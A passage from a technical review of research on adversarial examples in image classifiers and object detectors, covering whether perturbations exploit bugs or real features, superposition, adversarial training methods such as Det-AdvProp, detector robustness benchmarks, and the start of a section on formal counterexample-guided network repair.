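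In a toy example, a network became fragile even though the data contained no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and mislabelled a tenth of them. A simple classifier can tell the black images from the white ones even if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

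Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature with the same values on all real data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has them. This criticism is fair, but the relabelling result doesn't depend on the definition.

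In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, because the perturbations that didn't transfer to other models were the ones from which models learned nothing.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They use the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that succeed without adding or removing a predictive pattern in the data. To find them, they train four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for the random starting weights, and average the copies' outputs into one set of class probabilities, $\tilde f$. They then compare this average before and after the attack:

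$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{c_{y,t}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. The divisor $c_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the outputs for two normal images, one from the original class $y$ and one from the attacker's class $t$. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a deer and the score is near 1, the four copies' outputs change about as much as they differ between a real cat and a real deer, so the perturbation has probably changed a pattern they all learned. If the score is near 0, the copies' outputs hardly change, and the weakness is specific to the attacked network.

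Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, and ordinary perturbations gave 33.4% accuracy on normal images, against 7.8% for perturbations made by Nakkiran's method. They also applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while only 3.9% of the non-transferable examples kept it and 85.7% returned to the true label. Slight changes to the image evidently undo most attacks that exploit a network's bugs.

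The mixture depends on the size of the perturbation and on how the network was trained. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The researchers report three cut-offs for classifying an attack as a bug, and this is the loosest.

| Largest change | Ordinary network | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
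| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the common budget of 8/255, nearly every standard attack on an ordinary network changes patterns that other networks also use. But bugs are not rare at that budget, since Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of images. PGD continues after the first error and tends to follow the network's strongest signals, which are usually the predictive ones, so the table is better evidence of which perturbations PGD finds than of which ones exist.

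Sharpness-aware training, in the third column, perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs, and trains the network to do well even under the worst small change to those weights. Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss around a bug forms a narrow pit, whereas the loss around a feature-based example is about as smooth as around a normal image. The training made bugs rarer and raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to alter a shared pattern stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, about three brightness levels, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. So sharpness-aware training seems to remove much of the network's weakness to bugs, but not its weakness to small changes that alter shared patterns.

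The researchers think the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum, and they warn that the measure may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. They tested only one family of networks, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. All members of the ensemble share the same architecture, data and training method, so their agreement shows that the weakness isn't an accident of one run but doesn't show that it comes from the data.

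### Real patterns or artefacts of the method?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training method. They made a version of CIFAR-10 containing only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels, and another containing only robust features. On each version they trained networks in four ways. One used labels as usual. The others learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden parts of a picture, or by removing noise from it (diffusion). A simple classifier on top of each network then measured how much it had learned. For a feature set $g$ and training method $T$, Li and colleagues calculate

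$$RU(g,T)=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on } g}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

and take the lowest value across the four methods. The robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. Non-robust features worked well when the network learned from labels, but much less well under the other methods. Attacks showed the same divide. They transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

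This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The original claim was that the pattern is useful for predicting labels, and a shortcut that predicts the label on new photographs is consistent with that claim. But the experiment raises doubt about whether the pattern has much to do with deer, rather than with how networks learn to label deer.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can be an artefact, a possibility the debate has missed by assuming that every pattern is either signal or noise. A lens flare in a photograph is produced partly by the lens and isn't an object in the scene, but it isn't random and helps to locate the sun. Another of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a finite sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots near it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is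 but gives a false value for its height.

Buckner doesn't think a pattern is an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds, for example, see colours in each other's plumage even though it looks uniformly dark to people. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. A film director, for instance, may want lens flares. Buckner proposes looking for the cause of each type of pattern, checking whether the pattern appears under many different methods, and testing whether people can use it to intervene in the world as well as to predict.

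The experiment by Li and colleagues is close to the second of these tests, and non-robust features mostly fail it. A detector that has learned to recognise daylight partly from lens flare, for example, will do well on every test picture from the same camera but may fail when the manufacturer changes the lens. High accuracy on normal images therefore doesn't show whether a developer should want the network to keep a pattern.

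### What people can see in the perturbations

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small, individually meaningless parts of visible features such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on images relabelled by a fixed rule, so that only non-robust features could help. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt so that only the features of an adversarially trained network predicted the label. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

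On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. So the two kinds of feature overlap clearly on ImageNet but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

Psychologists have tested whether people respond to the same patterns. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 computer-generated patterns that a network had labelled as objects, such as "bagel". People picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. With perturbed handwritten digits, 89% of people guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance.

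These images differ from ordinary pixel perturbations, though. The patterns were not small changes hidden in an existing picture, and the attack on the digits changed up to 14% of the pixels, often in conspicuous places. In follow-up experiments, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people often made educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, helped by a short list of answers. When the experiments controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

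Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, although the photograph did not show one. One version had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat". The other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, so that it was the same size but no longer lined up with the picture. People chose the first version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the preference grew with the size of the change.

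That is good evidence that human vision also responds, if only faintly, to something in the perturbations, but it doesn't show that people can describe it. The participants had to choose one of the two pictures, and a slight preference across hundreds of people doesn't mean any of them could explain what made a photograph more cat-like.

Adversarial training makes the patterns much easier to recognise. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, which found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people, and they offer a mathematical explanation for a simple case. When two classes follow normal distributions with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the best ordinary classifier gives the inputs the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the example of cats and dogs, ear shape gets a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 10. A gradient attack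 therefore changes mostly the texture, which nobody notices. Adversarial training with an $L_2$ limit replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With $\lambda=1$, the weights become 0.38 for ear shape and 0.09 for texture. The same attack now has to change mostly the ears, and a person can see what it is doing.

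The readable perturbations come from the retrained network, so they show what it relies on after adversarial training. They do not show what was wrong with the original network, which limits their use for diagnosis.

### Too many features in too little space

Recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A network's layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. Superposition is the storage of more features than the space has dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. If feature $i$ is active to the degree $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$ (of length 1), then reading off feature $j$ gives

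$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's list of numbers. The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many together. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "car" by 0.05, raising each by 0.2 adds $100\times0.05\times0.2=1$ to the reading for "car", although nothing car-like has entered the picture.

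In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as normal images did, which fits the theory. They couldn't change superposition in that network to test its effect on robustness, so they can't say how much of the network's weakness it causes.

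*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicted the attacks on a simple linear network. The most effective perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$, where $W_e$ holds the weights that compress the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the two classes. The perturbations PGD found matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

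The study also found that attacks can transfer because separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent of each other, since each network then arranged its features differently. When the inputs were correlated in a way that forced the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions in a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate on normal images. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't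 necessary for them.

If they are right, transfer is a less certain sign of a real pattern than Crawford and colleagues assume. A perturbation that contains no pattern typical of the wrong class could still fool several networks because they all compress the data in the same way. The vulnerability would still come partly from the data, whose correlations shape the compression, but also from the size of the network.

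### Where to look for the fault

For a developer, the most useful question about an adversarial example is whether it would still fool the network after retraining. One caused by a bug probably wouldn't. In Nakkiran's experiment, only 0.8% of the non-transferable examples fooled a new network trained on the same data. The fault was in one set of weights, so collecting more photographs to fix it would waste effort. But the new network would have its own bugs, so methods that change how training sets the weights, such as sharpness-aware training, are a better response.

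Feature-based adversarial examples are more likely to recur. About half of the ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network in the same way, so the cause is something the two networks share, such as the data or the training objective. Engstrom and colleagues likewise conclude that removing bugs won't be enough unless models also learn the right features.

Changing the data alone may not be enough either. Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Networks trained normally on these images were more robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attack at 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially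 trained one. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. The network had apparently learned new fragile features from the filtered images. This result favours changing the training objective, at least for this kind of fault.

Nakkiran points out that perturbed training images can also do harm, because the relabelling experiment works in reverse. If an attacker imperceptibly pushes every training image towards another class by a fixed rule but leaves the correct labels in place, the network learns to associate the hidden pattern with the wrong class. From the original CIFAR-10 figures, he calculates that the network would then mislabel 43.7% of normal images by applying the rule in reverse. If the attacker had pushed cats towards "deer", for example, the network would label real deer as cats. Adversarial training avoids such a fixed pattern by recomputing the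 attack as the network changes.

A developer can check an adversarial example by training a few more copies of the model and testing the example on them. Cropping and rotating the image slightly to see whether the error disappears takes less computation. Copies that differ only in their random initialization can help distinguish a fault in one model's weights from a fault the copies share. To tell whether a shared fault comes from the data, the training method or the size of the network, the developer would need copies that differ in those respects too. Training them would take a lot of computation for a large object detector, and the experiments so far have used image classifiers, mostly on very small pictures.

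Even a clear answer does not resolve the critics' main complaint. A developer who knows that a perturbation exploits a pattern in the data has reason to look at the data, but still doesn't know which photographs to add or remove. None of these studies turned a set of perturbations into a description that predicts which new images a model will get wrong.

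## Can training on pixel perturbations improve an object detector?

A developer would not need a description of the fault if training on the perturbations improved the detector anyway. The best evidence that it can comes from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021). In that study, the training raised the mAP of six detectors on clean images, on images with added noise, blur or weather effects, and on photographs from a dataset the detectors had not trained on. The gains were modest, and an earlier attempt had made detectors much worse on clean images, so the result depends on how the training is done.

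### Two losses in one detector

A detector's loss has two parts:

$$L_{det}=L_{cls}+w\,L_{loc}$$

$L_{cls}$ measures errors in naming the objects, $L_{loc}$ measures errors in placing the boxes, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Both tasks use the same early layers, so an attack on one usually damages the other too. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, showed this on SSD, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass. They also found that the gradients of the two losses with respect to the image differ in size and often point in different directions.

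Suppose that raising one pixel value by a small unit would add 0.5 to the classification loss and subtract 0.4 from the box loss. An attack on the sum of the two losses would raise the pixel, which increases the sum by only 0.1 and makes the box easier to place. If raising the pixel subtracted 0.6 from the box loss instead, the attack would lower the pixel, which makes the object easier to classify. For a small step, these choices still increase the sum fastest. The drawback is probably that training on such attacks doesn't expose either task to a full-strength attack, so the detector doesn't learn to withstand one on either task.

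Zhang and Wang therefore attacked each loss separately, with one gradient step of up to 8 brightness levels, and trained on whichever of the two images had the higher total loss. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 on Pascal VOC, a photo dataset with 20 object classes. DAG is an attack that other researchers designed, and it was not used in training.

| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on boxes | DAG |
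|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| On attacks against the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| On the stronger of two separate attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Separate attacks worked better in every column, but the detector still lost 24 points on clean images. On COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8. Someone who expects constant attacks might accept that loss, but it makes the detector worse for a car's camera.

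The loss of accuracy on clean images depends partly on the network's design. *LipSSD* repeats this training with smaller perturbations, again on SSD and Pascal VOC. Clean mAP fell from 78.7 to 46.6 with batch normalisation layers, but only to 64.1 without them.

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

A batch normalisation layer rescales each of a network's internal signals to a standard range. For a signal $z$, it uses the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the current batch of training images:

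$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\eta}}$$

The tiny constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. The layer also stores running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, which it applies once the network is in use.

This is a problem if clean and attacked images produce different signals. Suppose a signal averages 0 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. A layer that stores those values moves the average clean image to −0.9 and shrinks the differences between clean images to less than half their original size.

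Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that this mismatch was a main reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, gives a classifier two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and an auxiliary one for attacked images. Both kinds of image share all the other weights, and each training step reduces the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The developer deletes the auxiliary set after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than usual.

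The table shows how this affected the performance of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, on ImageNet and three harder test sets. The middle column gives the results of training with the same kind of attacked images but a single set of statistics.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Attacked images, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images (error score, lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
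| ImageNet-A, difficult unaltered photographs (accuracy) | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, texture replaced (accuracy) | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

The ImageNet-A result is hard for the critics to explain because nobody altered those photographs, yet training on invisible perturbations still made the classifier better at them. Separate statistics explain only part of the gain, since the middle column also beats ordinary training. They matter more for other networks. On ResNet-152, an older design, training on attacked images with shared statistics lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.0 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8.

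AdvProp also takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's results get much worse when it is limited to the computation of an ordinary run.

### Det-AdvProp, step by step

Developers usually build a detector by fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier on detection images. The approach requiring the least computation would be to start from an AdvProp classifier. Chen and colleagues tried this with two sizes of EfficientDet, a family of detectors built on EfficientNet. The AdvProp classifier for the larger detector was 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one, and its error score on corrupted images was 6.1 points lower. But after up to 300 passes through the detection data, the detectors that started from AdvProp classifiers did about as well as those that started from ordinary ones, and sometimes worse.

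They then moved the attack into the fine-tuning itself. Each step of the resulting method, Det-AdvProp, runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct names and boxes.
2. Change each image by one FGSM step against the classification loss, which gives $\hat x_{cls}$.
3. Return to the original image and take one step against the box loss, which gives $\hat x_{loc}$.
4. Run both through the detector, and keep the one with the higher total loss:

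$$\hat x=\underset{x'\in\{\hat x_{cls},\,\hat x_{loc}\}}{\arg\max}\;L_{det}(x')$$

5. Compute the total loss on the clean image with the main statistics, and on $\hat x$ with the auxiliary ones.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of these two losses.

The rule in step 4 comes from Zhang and Wang. Unlike them, Chen and colleagues keep the clean images in training and usually perturb pixels by one brightness level instead of eight.

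They also tested the rule against alternatives on EfficientDet-D3, a medium-sized model in the family. With the rule, the detector scored 47.6 mAP on clean images and 30.8 on corrupted ones. Attacking only the classification loss gave 47.2 and 30.5, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the box attack. Keeping both attacked images, each with its own statistics, gave 46.7 and 30.6. Chen and colleagues think this regularises the detector too strongly for it to fit the clean images well.

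### How much did the detectors improve?

The corrupted images come from COCO-C, which applies 15 kinds of computer-generated damage, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, to COCO's validation images at five levels of severity. The third test measured how well the detectors trained on COCO found objects in Pascal VOC photographs. The table shows the change in mAP, compared with ordinary training, across six sizes of EfficientDet. AutoAugment is a set of changes that people can name, such as rotations, which a search program selected for training detectors.

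| Test images | AutoAugment | Det-AdvProp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | −0.1 to +0.2 | +0.3 to +0.8 | up to +1.1 |
| COCO-C, corrupted | +0.4 to +1.4 | +0.8 to +2.7 | +1.3 to +3.8 |
| Pascal VOC | −0.6 to +0.2 | +0.2 to +0.8 | +0.3 to +1.3 |

The gains of 1.1, 3.8 and 1.3 in the paper's summary therefore come from combining Det-AdvProp with AutoAugment. Det-AdvProp alone achieved about two thirds of each. EfficientDet-D4 scores 49.3 on clean images and 30.1 on corrupted ones, and Det-AdvProp raised the corrupted-image score by 2.7, about a seventh of the gap between the two.

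Det-AdvProp takes about three times as long as ordinary training, but the extra computation doesn't explain its gains. When Chen and colleagues trained two detectors the ordinary way for three times as long, clean mAP rose by only 0.1 and 0.2, and the scores on COCO-C and Pascal VOC did not change. Zhang and Wang's plain adversarial training, with perturbations of one level, lowered EfficientDet-D3's clean mAP from 46.8 to 45.3 but raised its mAP on corrupted images from 28.8 to 29.9, even though the training included no such corruptions.

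The gains on clean images call for some caution. For each detector size, Chen and colleagues chose between two kinds of attack by clean mAP, apparently on the same images they used for the final scores. One kind pushes the detector towards random wrong labels, and the other raises the loss on the correct answer. With the second kind, the three smallest detectors lost 0.1 to 0.3 mAP on clean images, so a gain of 0.3 could be partly due to this choice. The result on corrupted images is more reliable because training with either kind of attack improved all six detectors, by 0.7 to 2.7.

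This comes close to a fair test of the critics' claim that removing such faults does not remove realistic errors, and the results favoured the perturbations. But the corruptions on COCO-C are simulated, the gains on real photographs from Pascal VOC are small, and the comparison did not include the most obvious alternative, training on an equal number of new labelled photographs.

### Why would an invisible change help?

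One explanation is that the perturbations act as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting accidental details of its training images. If so, the gains should be greatest for large networks and small datasets, where overfitting is worst. Det-AdvProp's results fit both predictions. It raised clean mAP by at most 0.4 for the three smallest detectors and by at least 0.5 for the three largest. When Chen and colleagues trained detectors for a single class, the gain was 3.3 for donuts, with 1,585 training images, and 0.3 for people, with 66,808.

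Regularisation doesn't explain why these particular changes work. Xie and colleagues note that adding random noise to training images had not improved clean accuracy on ImageNet in earlier work. But the exact form of the attack hardly matters. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.3% without a limit on the size of the perturbation and 85.2% with one. The direction of the perturbation seems to matter more than its size.

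Another explanation is that the perturbations disrupt texture and so force a network to rely on shape. Stylized-ImageNet tests this by replacing the local texture of each picture while keeping its outlines. AdvProp raised accuracy on it from 21.8% to 26.6%, which is still very low. The gain supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a network that was better in general might also score higher. Chen and colleagues cite shape as a reason to expect gains in detectors, but COCO, COCO-C and Pascal VOC do not separate shape from texture.

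The third explanation concerns image frequency. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as edges and grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always at the same strength, and recorded the errors. An ordinary network failed often at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest. Tsuzuku and Sato found the same contrast, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023).

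Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes a network depend on broad patterns instead of fine ones. Fine patterns can be informative even when people can hardly see them. ImageNet classifiers that received only the high frequencies reached 50% accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence on non-robust features. A network that doesn't depend on fine patterns should do better when noise or blur spoils the detail, and worse when fog or low contrast changes the whole image. The table gives some of the results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

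| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Changed brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Eight of the 15 corruptions improved and seven got worse. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but another common summary, mean corruption error, also rose, from 100 to 108, where higher is worse. It divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging:

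$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{E_k(f)}{E_k(f_0)}$$

Here $E_k$ is the error on corruption $k$, $f$ is the retrained network and $f_0$ is the ordinary one. Retraining raised the error in fog from 10.0% to 27.4%, so fog contributes a ratio of 2.7. For a car's camera, a network that handles grain well but makes many errors in fog could easily be worse than the ordinary one.

Frequency doesn't explain all the results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, and accuracy on the thickest version of the actual fog corruption fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns. The same study tested AutoAugment, which, unlike adversarial training, uses image changes that have names. It did much better than adversarial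 training, with 86.1% average accuracy and 94.6% in fog, even after the researchers had removed its brightness and contrast changes.

Det-AdvProp only partly fits the account. The detector improved most on noise, as the account predicts (by 4.36 mAP for one kind), but it improved on all 15 corruptions, including those where the account predicts losses. The smaller perturbations and the separate treatment of clean images may have prevented these losses, but Chen and colleagues did not test which was responsible.

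### Detectors under attack in 2026

Recent research on detectors has mostly returned to defence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks on seven detectors, because earlier papers had used different datasets and measures. Three of the attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features, while EBAD and CAA change the labels it gives to objects, with CAA exploiting which objects tend to appear together. The fourth attack, PhantomSponges, adds the same pattern to every image to create false detections.

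They fine-tuned YOLOv3, a widely used one-pass detector, on attacked Pascal VOC images and tested it on others. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50, using the strongest versions of EBAD and CAA.

| Fine-tuning images | Clean | OSFD | EBAD | CAA | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
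| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD lowered mAP on clean images by 2.3 points, far less than the 24-point drop in Zhang and Wang's experiment, and it also protected against attacks not used in training. Training on the mixture also protected against EBAD, where training on OSFD alone was weak, but lowered clean mAP by another half a point. When Winter and colleagues added clean images until the CAA images made up only a quarter of the training set, clean mAP recovered by only about 2 points, while mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

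The row for clean images is a useful control. YOLOv3 had been trained on COCO, and fine-tuning it on unaltered Pascal VOC photographs raised its mAP under a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. Ordinary data from the right source therefore removed about half of the apparent weakness to that attack, but it had almost no effect against OSFD.

These results probably overstate how well the retrained detectors would withstand a determined attacker. Winter and colleagues prepared the attacked training images in advance, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes them as the weights change. They also tested the retrained detectors on the same set of attacks as before, and an attacker who optimised against the new weights could well do more damage.

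Newer detectors looked more robust, but no attack in the benchmark was made specifically for them. DINO, a transformer detector, lost between 15% and 40% of its mAP to OSFD perturbations made on other detectors, and less than 5% to the other attacks. But a direct attack on DETR, an older transformer detector, cut its mAP from 80.3 to 13.2. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised its mAP to 66.6.

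Protection often fails to extend to a new kind of attack. *AdROD* (2026) describes tests in which detectors trained on solid adversarial patches faced semi-transparent overlays on stop signs. The detector trained with patches on people did noticeably worse than the one trained with patches on stop signs. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers alternately retrained a patch and the detector YOLOv10 against each other and found that adversarial training alone was not enough. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), even RobustDet, a 2022 design that adapts its filters to clean or attacked images, has a gap of at least 20 mAP between its results on clean images and on attacked ones.

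It is also possible to correct some of this sensitivity without any adversarial examples. *LipSSD* describes a detector whose layers limit how far a change in the input can move the output. For a network $g$ with limit $K$,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

On KITTI, a set of street scenes, a version of this detector matched ordinary SSD on clean images (80.0 compared with 79.8) and scored 53.8 compared with SSD's 22.9 under an attack on classification. On Pascal VOC, it lost 13.6 points on clean images. When both detectors also had Zhang and Wang's training, it did slightly worse than SSD against the attacks used in that training, but up to 15 points better against others.

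Huang, Chen and Lin report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that adversarial training remains the basis of the leading classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking. They also found that it makes a network's internal features less diverse, which may partly explain why it lowers accuracy on clean images.

Realistic image degradation is a separate problem that recent detectors have not solved. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows that mAP falls steadily for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer RT-DETR as synthetic corruption gets stronger. Winter and colleagues say it is still unclear whether adversarial training on a standard dataset carries over to different weather, lighting or cameras.

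### Correction without a diagnosis

Det-AdvProp makes a small but real correction to a detector without requiring anyone to know what was wrong with it. It changes the weights, the improvement holds on images that weren't used in training, and overall clean accuracy doesn't drop when the developer picks a suitable attack.

Even after training, the perturbations don't show the developer what was wrong with the detector. Chen and colleagues broke down the errors of their largest detector, trained with both Det-AdvProp and AutoAugment, by how much mAP it would gain if each type of error disappeared. The figure fell from 3.47 to 3.19 for missed objects and from 2.10 to 1.97 for wrong names, but rose from 4.09 to 4.26 for boxes drawn on empty background. A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to work on next, but it comes from labelled test images and would be available without any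 attack. The donut detector's large gain suggests that 1,585 pictures were too few, but the developer could have guessed that from the number of pictures alone.

The frequency maps come closer to a diagnosis because they yield a description a person can understand, that the network depends too much on fine detail. This description correctly predicts trouble with noise and several kinds of blur. However, Yin and colleagues obtained it by adding known waves to images, not by examining adversarial examples. When they used a similar description of fog to train the network on noise with the same frequencies, it got worse at handling foggy images.

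## When can a network be repaired from counterexamples that have no meaning?

A developer can repair a network from meaningless counterexamples if someone has already written down what the network must do. In formal repair, this specification defines the fault, so a counterexample only has to violate the specification. A program can then find and remove violations and check the result without anyone inspecting the counterexamples. The developer gets a proof that the repaired network meets the specification, but only for the inputs the specification covers.

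### The verify-and-repair loop

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) builds a specification from pairs of sets, each with a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs for them. One of its examples is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice. One rule is that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

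Robustness to pixel perturbations has the same form. $X$ contains every image within epsilon of a given photograph, and $Y$ contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score.

To search for violations, a program needs a number that shows how well an output meets the requirement. This is the satisfaction function $f_{\mathrm{sat}}$, which is negative exactly when the output is unacceptable. The repair problem for a network $N$ with weights $\theta$ is then

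$$\min_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\mathrm{sat}}\big(N_\theta(x)\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } x\in X$$

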